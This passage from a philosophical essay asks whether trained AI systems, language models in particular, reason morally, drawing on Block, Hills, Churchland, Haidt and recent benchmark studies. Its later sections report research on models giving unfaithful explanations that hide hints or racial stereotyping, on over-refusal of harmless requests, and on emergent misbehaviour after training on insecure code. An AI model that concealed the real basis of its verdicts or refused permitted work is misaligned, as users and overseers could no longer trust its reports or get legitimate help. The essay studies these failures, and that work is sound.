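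The training data give no basis for choosing between them. Let the score be *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ − 0.5, where the 0.5 is fixed. In every training case *x*₁ equals *x*₂, so only the sum of the two weights affects the error. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same error as 0.1 and 0.9. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them by the same amount, so both are 0.5 when their sum reaches 1. Each new case then scores exactly zero, halfway between the two verdicts.

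Adding the surgeon and the blind man to the training data would separate the weights, but somebody has to think of such cases first. The problem is worse in practice because nobody gives the classifier the value of *x*₁. It would have to infer from the description whether anyone comes to harm, which is much harder than detecting a word. A learner biased toward simple functions will therefore tend to classify by the words.

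The two classifiers already differ, because they *would* respond differently to a new case. The relevant capacity is what philosophers call reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons and change one's conduct when the reasons change. The harm classifier has a little of it. Semler requires more: sensitivity to ethical considerations, recognition of moral reasons *as* moral reasons, and control over one's decisions in the light of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that steers around people's feet responds to something that matters morally, but it steers around chair legs in the same way. The harm classifier does better, since it separates harm from everything else, but it uses harm only as another column of data that happens to predict the label, not as a reason.

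### A table with every right answer

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent, because of how each processes information internally. If so, at least for intelligence, the difference between competence and mere performance does not lie only in what a system would do in new cases, and no amount of behavioural testing would be enough to reveal it.

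Block's example is a machine that converses by looking up answers. Its programmers list every possible conversation lasting, say, an hour in which one party comes across as sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with that remark and prints the next line. After the second remark, it finds one that starts with the whole exchange so far, and so on until the hour is up. It can answer questions nobody has asked before, because the list covers all of them. Yet he held that the machine has no intelligence of its own, since its programmers did all the thinking when they made the list.

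The moral version can be small enough to build. If the care robot counts whole hours from 0 to 23, there are only 24 × 11 × 2 = 528 possible cases. Someone could calculate the weighted sum for each, print a list of the verdicts and give it to a second robot, which would then behave exactly like the first. This also casts doubt on whether the first robot reasons, because few people would say that it does so just because it multiplies and adds a few numbers.

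With 100 yes-or-no features, the list would have about 10³⁰ rows, too many for anyone to write out. But Block's argument requires only that such a list be possible in principle. If a system could give every right answer without thinking, then giving right answers is not the same as thinking.

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the lack is in its linguistic behaviour. On his view, the programmers supplied the machine's replies, much as a friend might whisper lines to a man courting a woman. If this is right, we can deny that the machine is intelligent without appealing to its inner processes. But the woman would hear the same words if they were the man's own, so she has to find out about the friend to know what kind of behaviour it is. Likewise, a list of a machine's verdicts would not show whether someone had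 supplied them in this way.

A similar thought experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines a Moral Decision Machine with a vast database of human decisions and the facts surrounding each one. In a new situation, the machine finds a record whose relevant facts match and does what the human did. Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds to moral reasons, because those reasons depend on the facts, the human in the record responded to them, and the machine reproduces that response whenever the facts recur. He still denies that it is a moral agent, because it only defers to others.

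Gudmunsen's own example gives grounds for doubting that the machine reasons. In a negotiation with a hostage-taker, the machine begins by copying a very cautious negotiator. When the hostage-taker refuses to surrender, the facts have changed, so the machine searches again. The best match is now an aggressive negotiator who immediately decides to storm the building. Gudmunsen considers this erratic but not incompetent. However, a cautious negotiator would have had a plan in case the talks failed, and an aggressive one would not have started with talks. The machine has joined the first half of one plan to the second half of another. Someone who reasons makes her later decisions fit the reasons for her earlier ones, which copying a series of decisions does not ensure.

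### Moral understanding

Someone who merely reaches correct verdicts lacks what the philosopher Alison Hills calls moral understanding, a grasp of how moral reasons connect with moral conclusions. Semler lists the six abilities that Hills requires for understanding why something is so. On the ward, the conclusion might be that the robot should leave a patient alone, and the reason might be that she knows what she is refusing and is in little danger. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. They can also do the last two in a similar but not identical case.

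A nurse who understands that informed refusals deserve respect will see that this also applies to a patient who refuses physiotherapy. The care robot can't make that connection, because it has no input for physiotherapy. It can't follow an explanation either, because telling it this principle would not change any of its weights.

Hills also gives an example of someone who has a moral belief without understanding it. Eleanor enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts this. Gudmunsen points out that someone in her position might fail to conclude that eating chicken is wrong. A dataset of labelled cases is like a very large number of such conversations, in which the friend gives verdicts without reasons. A learner may work out the reasons from enough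 verdicts, but it may instead learn only which words tend to go with which verdicts.

Hills's abilities are all things a thinker can do, so critics can use them as a stricter test than correct verdicts, and engineers can use them as a specification. The lifeboat network's second program already supplied a reason for a given conclusion, in a crude way, by changing one input at a time and reporting that the bribe made the difference. Language models can take in an explanation and write one, but experiments are needed to find out whether the explanation matches what produced the verdict.

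### Reasoning as a role

Functionalists reply to the critic that any process that plays the role of reasoning is reasoning. To play that role, a process must take in considerations, count each for or against an act, discard any that turn out to be mistaken, apply the same standard to related cases, and settle what to do. On this view, a machine whose states do all this is reasoning.

Gudmunsen distinguishes two kinds of functionalism about moral agency. One requires only the right behaviour and outward functions, so a moral agent need not have a mind. The other, which he prefers, requires beliefs and desires but treats them as functional states. This second kind has an answer to Block, because a look-up table behaves correctly without any states that play the roles of belief and desire. It also has an answer to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, because taking something as a reason would be another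 functional state that a machine might have.

Functionalism alone does not settle which machines qualify. Gudmunsen thinks artificial systems commonly have beliefs and desires in the functional sense, but in 2023 he knew of none that responded adequately to moral reasons without merely deferring. Semler, who also takes a functionalist approach, argues that the systems of the time had no mental states at all.

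Functionalism implies that a machine's training history does not by itself determine whether it reasons. Suppose someone copied a trained network's weights by hand into a second machine that had never seen an example. The two machines would carry out the same computation, so if either reasons, both do. The second premise of the simplicity objection contrasts weighing considerations with applying a fitted pattern to a new case. A functionalist can reject this contrast, because the pattern that training produces may be a way of weighing considerations.

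Arithmetic offers a clear example of training that produces a method. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reported on a small network trained to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, using 30% of the possible sums. At first the network memorised those sums, much like a look-up table, and failed on the others. With further training it began to get the others right. When the researchers examined its weights, they found that it had learned to represent numbers as rotations around a circle and to add them by combining the rotations. The network consisted entirely of fitted values at both stages and gave the right answers to its training sums at both, but it had a general method only at the later stage.

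A method for adding is much simpler than moral reasoning, and the result is no evidence that any network has learned to reason morally. But it does show that a network can contain only fitted values and still have a method. Whether a given network weighs considerations therefore depends on how it works inside. The care robot performs only part of the role. It adds up considerations, but it can't discard a mistaken one or ask whether another should count.

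### Churchland on rules

Another reply draws on Paul Churchland's *Rules*, which argues that human moral skill is itself trained pattern recognition and that rules are secondary to it. If he is right, a machine that has only learned patterns is like us in that respect.

Churchland begins with creatures that cannot state a rule. Chimpanzees have no language, but an adult will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and may give the food back. His Aunt Betty lost all use of language after a stroke, but she could still comfort a crying child and share out pastries fairly. Nobody becomes a good basketball player by memorising 10,000 rules, because the game moves too fast to find the relevant one in time.

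Churchland describes networks of neurons in place of rules. His example is a small network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input cells with 80 connections each, or 327,680 in total, and experience adjusts the strengths of these connections until the network can sort faces into five emotions. Moral perception works in the same way on a larger scale. The brain builds up prototypes, or typical situations it has met many times, and matches each new situation to the prototype that fits best. A child who sees Johnny slip a banana out of Michael's lunch bag recognises a theft within a second and tells Johnny off.

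These examples are good evidence that people can act well without consulting rules, but weaker evidence that they can do so without reasoning. Aunt Betty had spoken for decades before her stroke, so she may have learned some of her fairness through language, and she may have gone on reasoning without language afterward. Rosemary Varley and colleagues found that some people with severe aphasia could still do arithmetic and work out what another person falsely believed. Churchland says that a chess master does not search through moves as a computer does. Experts do see promising moves at a glance, but they also check them by working out how the opponent could reply.

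The child in the classroom may be wrong too, since Johnny may have been taking back a banana that Michael stole earlier. Churchland accepts that people often misread situations this way, and that they correct the mistake, sometimes with other people's help, when further facts don't fit the prototype. He describes moral argument similarly. Opponents in the abortion debate cite rules about life and bodily control, but he thinks they really disagree about whether an early fetus is relevantly like a person or like a cluster of cells. Each side points out similarities, hoping the other will see the case differently.

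This is a plausible account of much moral argument, but what it describes is still reasoning. Someone who asks whether a fetus is more like a newborn or more like an acorn is considering reasons, even if no rule comes up. A classifier that only assigns each case to its nearest prototype does what the child does in the first second, but nothing comparable to her discovering that she has accused the wrong boy.

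### Reasons that people find afterwards

A defender may say that this picture makes human moral reasoning look better than it is. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons to support them, as a lawyer does for a client. Much of his evidence comes from interviews he conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. In one story they used, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Most participants said this was wrong and gave reasons, such as the danger of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded these dangers, participants often dropped the reason but kept the verdict, and some said they just knew it was wrong.

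The interviews may exaggerate the effect. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many people do not believe the story's claim that nobody is harmed. These people have a reason for their verdict, but the interviewer has told them to ignore it.

In a Swedish experiment, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked people how far they agreed with various moral statements, and used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two statements after people had answered. They then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had first said. These arguments cannot have produced the original answers, so people can give a sincere and coherent justification that played no part in their judgment.

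Defenders of trained machines can add that human decisions are about as opaque as a network's. Nobody can read a person's motives from her neurons, and her own report of them may be wrong. Courts rely on the best available explanation of what a defendant did, and might do the same with a machine. This is a fair reply to anyone who refuses to credit a machine with reasoning solely because its workings are obscure. People also justify their decisions after the fact, so doing so does not by itself set a machine apart from them.

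Even when an intuition comes first, reasoning can correct it later, just as a typist whose fingers move without thought still goes back to fix mistakes. Haidt's own model allows for this. He thinks that people seldom reason their way out of an intuition on their own, but that they influence one another's judgments by giving reasons, and that private reflection sometimes produces a new intuition that competes with the first.

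Reasons people find after acting can also affect what they do next. Suppose a nurse reports a patient's refusal on instinct, then justifies this by saying that the patient was confused. A colleague points out that yesterday she didn't report an equally confused patient's refusal, and that the only difference is that today's patient has a foreign accent. The nurse's justification may have been a rationalisation when she gave it, but now she has to give it up, report yesterday's refusal as well, or admit that the accent influenced her. If she accepts the point, she will treat the next patient differently.

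The ward can retrain a care robot that makes the same mistake, but then the nurses do the reasoning and the robot receives only their revised verdicts. To take part in the reasoning, the robot would need to be able to take the colleague's remark as an objection and, because of that objection, change its verdict on this patient and others like her.

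## What do tests of language models show about the reasoning behind their verdicts?

If someone tells a language model that it judged two patients differently only because of an accent, it will usually agree, revise its verdict and explain the revision, none of which the care robot can do. But the model's explanation may have as little to do with its verdict as the reasons that people in the Swedish experiment gave for answers they had never chosen. Language models are by far the largest test of learning morality from human records, and researchers have tried several ways to find out what produces their moral answers.

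### What the models learn from

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. When a letter to an advice column describes a broken promise, the model will predict the columnist's reply better if its weights capture how breaking a promise affects blame. Pretraining therefore rewards learning how reasons connect with verdicts, though it rewards predicting bad arguments as much as good ones.

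Companies then train the model on sample answers and human ratings. Raters typically compare two answers, *A* and *B*, and a second network learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Two answers with the same score are equally likely to win, and an answer that is one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. The company then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores.

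Written principles can play a part in training too. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become training data. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Such principles affect a model's weights through the examples that people or other models produce using them, and are not put into the model as lines of code.

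A language model is a behaviourally trained agent only in a loose sense, since its builders may use written rules to train it. To apply the simplicity objection here, a critic has to widen the objection's first premise to cover text, ratings and principles. The rest of the objection can stay the same, because the trained model still consists of fitted values.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each sentence becomes input for the next, so a consideration raised early can affect the verdict. The lifeboat classifier computed its verdict in one pass, with no written steps in between.

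### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered restricting the conversation to morality. The machine would pass if the judge could not tell it from the person, so the judge would not need to settle which ethical theory is correct.

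Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that such a test rewards being good at talking about morality. A Kantian might accept this, because Kant cared about the reasoning behind an act, but a utilitarian would care more about what the machine does. Many parents also regard small children as moral agents before the children can explain themselves. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore turned to anonymous descriptions of what a machine and a person did. But a judge might recognise the machine because it behaved better than the person, and it would be odd to fail it for that. In their comparative version, the judge says which of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if the judge does not pick it more often than the human. A machine could still pass this version on average and do something terrible that no decent person would do.

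Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected to the whole approach in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016). A machine that aims to imitate people can pass by deception or despite poor reasoning, and trying to seem human may make it behave worse than it could. They proposed verification instead, in which designers build a transparent reasoning process and check that it reliably leads to the right behaviour. This is a sensible demand for a machine with a few hundred lines of rules, but nobody can yet check a language model's billions of weights in this way, so researchers mostly still test what the models write.

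In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues report a version of the comparative test using OpenAI's GPT-4. A representative sample of 299 American adults rated explanations of why an act was or was not wrong, without knowing that GPT-4 had written half of them. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every scale, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers then asked which explanations came from a computer, participants did better than chance. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, and it may have failed because its answers were recognisably better.

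In a 2025 paper by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 501 Americans rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5 Turbo above those of a representative sample of Americans. In a second study, the researchers set a higher standard by comparing GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had given in *The Ethicist*, his New York Times column. The 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

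These results show that people find the models' moral writing persuasive. They give practical reduction some support, since advice that many readers find thoughtful and correct is probably not terrible. But the companies also trained the models to write answers people prefer, using the score *r* to estimate how likely people are to prefer an answer. A model that beats a columnist in a preference test has therefore done what its training rewarded, whether or not its answer was better reasoned. Lazar adds in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway raters. The raters also judged what the models wrote about other people's dilemmas, not how the models acted in dilemmas of their own.

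### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and ten colleagues published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in Nature. They argue that existing tests measure moral performance but cannot establish moral competence. One of the colleagues, the philosopher Joshua May, complains in his university's UAB Reporter (2026) that talk of "moral expertise" presumes a capacity for which no tests exist.

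The main problem for tests of language models is the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A functionalist will reject that contrast, as in the simplicity objection. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) more usefully describes the problem as a model imitating the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Experiments can look for this by changing the cases, which should expose a lack of such commitments.

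Haas and colleagues therefore want to test models on cases that they cannot have been trained on and that are likely to prompt a familiar but wrong answer. One of their examples is artificial insemination that makes a man both father and half-brother to a child, as happens when his own father donates the sperm. The family tree looks like the result of incest, so a model that relied on the resemblance would object to incest that nobody had committed.

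Haas and colleagues also describe the problem of moral multidimensionality, in which a verdict depends on many considerations and on how they interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. They propose to systematically vary both the morally relevant and the irrelevant details within each case.

Suppose such a test uses a case from the ward, in which a model should tell the doctor about a patient's refusal if she is in danger and does not understand what she is refusing, and should otherwise leave the matter alone. The testers vary these two facts, the day of the week, and whether the answers are labelled with letters or numbers. This makes 2⁴ = 16 versions of the case, and "tell" is correct in four of them. A model that always answered "leave" would be right in the other 12, or 75%, without responding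 to anything about the patient.

The testers can detect this by comparing versions that differ in only one detail. Each of the four details gives eight such pairs. Changing whether the patient is in danger should change the verdict in the four pairs where she does not understand, and changing whether she understands should change it in the four pairs where she is in danger. Changing the day or the labels should never change it. The model that always answers "leave" never changes its verdict, so it passes on the day and the labels but fails on danger and understanding. A model that had stored all 16 verdicts would pass every comparison, so the cases also have to be new.

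The remaining problem is pluralism. Some moral norms differ between cultures, so there may be no single set of answers to test against, and Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. People within one society also disagree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models' verdicts matched people's where people largely agreed. Where people were divided, the models captured much less of the variety and relied on a narrower set of values. A person can reason well and still reach a minority verdict, so a mismatch with people's verdicts is not in itself a failure of reasoning. But we would expect a facsimile of moral reasoning to repeat the majority's reasons on a divisive question.

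May does not think that current systems have moral competence, although he allows that future ones might.

### Picking out what matters

Most earlier tests could not have distinguished competence from performance. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with some reference answer. Only 33 asked for a justification, and 28 checked whether the verdicts were consistent. By their count, only one paper gave models raw information and required them to pick out the morally relevant details. In the others, whoever wrote the case had already picked those details out.

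In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference. They divided moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying why they matter, combining them into a verdict, and noticing what further information would help. They gave 12 published cases to six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to members of the public. Then 590 people compared pairs of anonymous answers on each task.

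On these published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any task. GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features, scoring 0.33 above the human answers. The researchers calculated scores with the same kind of formula used for training on ratings, and under that formula a gap of 0.33 means raters would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 58% of the time. The human answers were better than average because the researchers had picked the best of several for each case.

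For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now scored 0.35 below the public at finding the relevant features, so raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 also did significantly worse than the public, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. None of the six did significantly worse than the public at giving reasons for the features it had found or at drawing a conclusion from them.

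This suggests that some models from early 2025 could argue from morally relevant facts but had trouble finding them. The evidence is not strong, since each experiment had only 12 cases and the models wrote in a different style from the people. Raters also saw no significant difference between the public's answers and those of professional moral philosophers. Either the philosophers were no better at these tasks, or the raters could not tell. If the raters could not tell, their comparison of people with models is weaker too.

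The same group reached a more favourable result with newer models and a different method. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then repeated the request with different distractions: irrelevant details in the case, an emotional story before it, or an unrelated conversation beforehand. This method doesn't require anyone to decide which features are relevant, because a competent model should name much the same ones with and without the distraction.

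To compare two lists, the researchers used a program that turns each feature into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. Phrases whose numbers point in exactly the same direction have a similarity of 1. The average similarity between lists made with and without distractions was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from two unrelated cases. When distractions were added, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, often scored no higher than the level for unrelated cases, so the test can detect failure. However, the distractions often changed how many features the large models listed.

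Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same vague list for every case. An average can also hide a serious omission. Suppose a model names ten features of a case, and after the distraction nine have a close match, at 0.95, and the tenth a poor one, at 0.45. The average is 0.90, higher than any of the eight models achieved, but the poorly matched feature may be the promise that ought to settle the verdict. The result is good evidence that large models of 2026 retain the general moral content of a short text, but weaker evidence about whether they notice a single decisive detail.

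### Marking the argument

*MoReBench* (2025) marks the reasoning itself. Philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing the points a good analysis should cover, usually 10 to 30, with a weight for each. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and another language model checks it against the scheme. The best models earned only about 60 to 75% of the marks.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores are misleadingly low. The philosophers had to list everything worth considering, whereas the models had to write a reasonable answer, and a good answer does not mention every relevant point. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes too, and measured how much of the philosophers' content appeared in them. The table shows some of their results for 100 dilemmas, as percentages.

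| Model | Marks for its analysis | Share of the philosophers' points in its own marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' marks by an average of 18.4 points. So a mark of 70% does not mean that a model's moral reasoning is 30% deficient.

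The last two rows of the table are evidence against Zhu and Lazar's more optimistic conclusion, that the models are much better at moral *reasoning* than people had believed. Mistral 7B v0.1 is a small model from 2023, yet its marking schemes contained more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. If a weak model can do this, listing considerations probably takes little more than wide familiarity with what people say about such dilemmas. The stronger models are clearly ahead only when they must organise the considerations into an analysis. Zhu and Lazar say that writing a scheme demonstrates knowledge, and that organising a sound answer is a different ability.

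Using a language model to mark moral arguments also raises a difficulty, because it can mark them reliably only if it can recognise a morally relevant point, and the benchmark is partly meant to test that ability. Kilov and colleagues compare this to having students mark each other's homework.

### The same case in other words

A person who judges a case by its merits should give the same verdict when someone rewords it. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' choices between two options could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral preferences were untenable. Haas and colleagues mention a related result in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions when they had to write a short answer instead of choosing from a list.

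Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found a more systematic fault in models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas however the question was worded, a bias that the people in the study did not show. Such a model might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether she should tell the doctor, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep quiet. It could give a respectable argument for each answer.

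Irrelevant emotional stories can also shift models' moral judgments. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Andrew Shaw and colleagues in which placing such stories near a moral question shifted judgments by more than 30%, even when the case was fairly clear. Kilov and colleagues used the same stories as distractions. The two results are compatible because Shaw's study measured judgments, while Kilov's measured lists of features. A model might keep naming the same considerations while its verdict changed for some other reason, in which case those considerations would not have settled the verdict.

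Consistency across different cases is a harder test. Lazar describes an experiment with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. They asked models 20 times to choose between each version and an unrelated outcome, and checked whether the models chose more desirable versions more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, while GLM 4.5 Base, which had only been pretrained, scored 10%.

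Training after pretraining evidently makes a model's values more coherent, but a score below 80% still means many lapses, even though the models almost always ranked the seven versions correctly when asked directly. Lazar's group found more coherence on subjects close to those covered in companies' safety training. Lazar considers coherence the best evidence that something underlies a model's judgments, because current models can easily justify either side of a question. People are often incoherent too, as Lazar acknowledges, but other people point this out and hold them to what they said before.

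### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation is faithful if the considerations it mentions are the ones that produced the answer. A sensible explanation can still be unfaithful. The most direct test is to introduce something that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Before each question, they showed the model sample questions arranged so that the right answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for (A) and almost never mentioned the pattern.

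In one morally loaded test, the model read a short story and had to say which of two characters, who differed in race or another social category, had done something discreditable. The researchers switched a weak piece of evidence from one character to the other, so a model that relied on it would have changed its answer. The models often picked the character who fitted the stereotype both times. They gave weight to the evidence in one explanation and dismissed it in the other, and they mentioned race in neither, so someone who read only one explanation would have seen nothing wrong.

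Models that write out long chains of reasoning are somewhat better at reporting what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These were factual questions, so the percentages may not carry over to moral ones, and newer models may differ.

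Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), also at Anthropic, used another method. They cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, and then let it answer. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the reasoning did not produce it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly from task to task. When a model can do a long calculation only by writing out the steps, its answer has to depend on them. A model can usually reach a verdict on an everyday moral case without any steps, so there is more room for the steps to be an afterthought.

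A model that fails to mention one influence on its verdict may still have relied on the reasons it gave, just as the nurse in the earlier example may have been influenced by both the patient's confusion and her accent. The Swedish participants' explanations were also no more faithful than the models'. But these experiments do show that a model's well-written reasons are not enough to answer the simplicity objection. Those reasons count as reasoning only if the verdict depends on them, and researchers can check that only by changing the reasons or the facts behind them.

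### Training on reasons

If a model trained only on verdicts could learn the wrong pattern, training it on reasons too might help. A clean comparison would train two copies of a pretrained model on the same cases and verdicts, but show only one copy why each verdict was right. Both would then judge cases unlike those in the training set.

Teaching reasons might work for a language model even though it would be useless for the care robot. Suppose that, in the four training cases where harm always went together with a harm word such as "hit" or "poison", each verdict of "wrong" came with the label "because someone was harmed". A new network could predict this label from the words as easily as it predicted the verdict, so it might still learn to classify by the words. A language model has already been trained on the word "harm" in millions of other contexts, including many with no knives or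 poison, so the reason can help it use a distinction that it has already learned.

There is good evidence that training on reasons helps language models outside ethics. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues trained small models on tasks such as common-sense questions and arithmetic problems. Models trained to produce both answers and reasons did better than models trained only on answers, and needed fewer examples. They did not have to write out reasons during testing, so the training on reasons must have improved whatever produced their answers.

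The experiments on moral conduct isolate the effect of reasons less cleanly. Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) compared training on a list of specific principles with training on a single one, roughly that the model should do what is best for humanity. Their largest models learned from the single principle to avoid faults it did not name, such as expressing a wish for power, though specific principles still gave finer control. In December 2024, OpenAI reported on deliberative alignment, a method that teaches models the text of its safety policies and trains them to reason about it before they answer. Its o1 model resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did, and refused fewer harmless requests, but the two models also differed in many other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of a reason. They found that training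 GPT-4o to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated conversations, but not if the training requests explained that the code was for a security class.

Lazar gives an example of a model learning to refuse without learning when refusal is justified. He, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, in cases where helping would harm nobody. For comparison, they included requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok was willing to help with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better, though they also refused too often. Lazar thinks models refuse too often because training them to follow their own rules also leads them to enforce everybody else's. He also thinks Anthropic's emphasis on open-ended moral reasoning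 helps explain Claude's better judgment, but the companies' methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove it.

OpenAI has since moved in a similar direction, reorganising its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company wants the new structure to explain why a model should act as it does, and is exploring training methods that would help models understand the principles. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company acknowledges its current models do not fully reflect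 the new version.

The choice of examples will matter as much as the explanations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example is overdetermined when, say, honesty, kindness and the user's wishes all favour the same reply. A model could learn that reply by attending to any one of these values, so only a case where they conflict shows which one it has learned to follow.

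## Is morality an emergent or statistical feature of the system?

A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody searching through them would find anything they would call honesty. Defenders of trained agents reply that wholes often have properties that their parts lack. Some people are honest, for example, although no single brain cell is.

This reply has an emergent form, about the system as a whole, and a statistical form, about its conduct over many cases. Either can be true without the other. The printed list of the care robot's verdicts has exactly the same regularity as the robot's conduct, but it has no interacting parts from which anything could emerge. Conversely, a model could have a well-organised internal representation of honesty that hardly affects what it does.

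### Weak and strong emergence

A standard illustration of emergence is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are. A group of five cells called a glider returns to its original shape after four steps, one square further along the diagonal, so it seems to travel across the grid although no cell moves.

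The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) calls a property of a whole weakly emergent if we can derive it from the parts, but only by working through their interactions step by step. David Chalmers (2006) calls a property strongly emergent if it arises from the parts but nobody could deduce it from them even in principle. He thinks consciousness is the one clear example.

Engineers can work with weak emergence. If a model's honesty follows from its weights, changing the weights can change it, a copy of the weights will have it too, and any lapse has a cause that somebody could find. Engineers couldn't work with strong emergence in this way, because the computer calculates a model's output from its weights and its input. Strongly emergent honesty might make no difference to the output, in which case no test of the output could detect it, or it might make the computer depart from its program, which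 engineers would treat as a hardware fault.

*The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) relies only on weak emergence. Its speculative hypothesis is that a suitably designed AI system could first learn patterns in moral cases, then abstract rules from them, and finally find patterns that people have missed across whole systems of rules.

Weak emergence is also very common. Traffic jams are weakly emergent, and so is the lifeboat network's ability to detect an overloaded boat, which no single weight can do. The claim that morality *could* emerge in this way means only that nothing rules it out. Showing that it has emerged in a particular machine requires evidence about that machine.

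### Virtue as a probability

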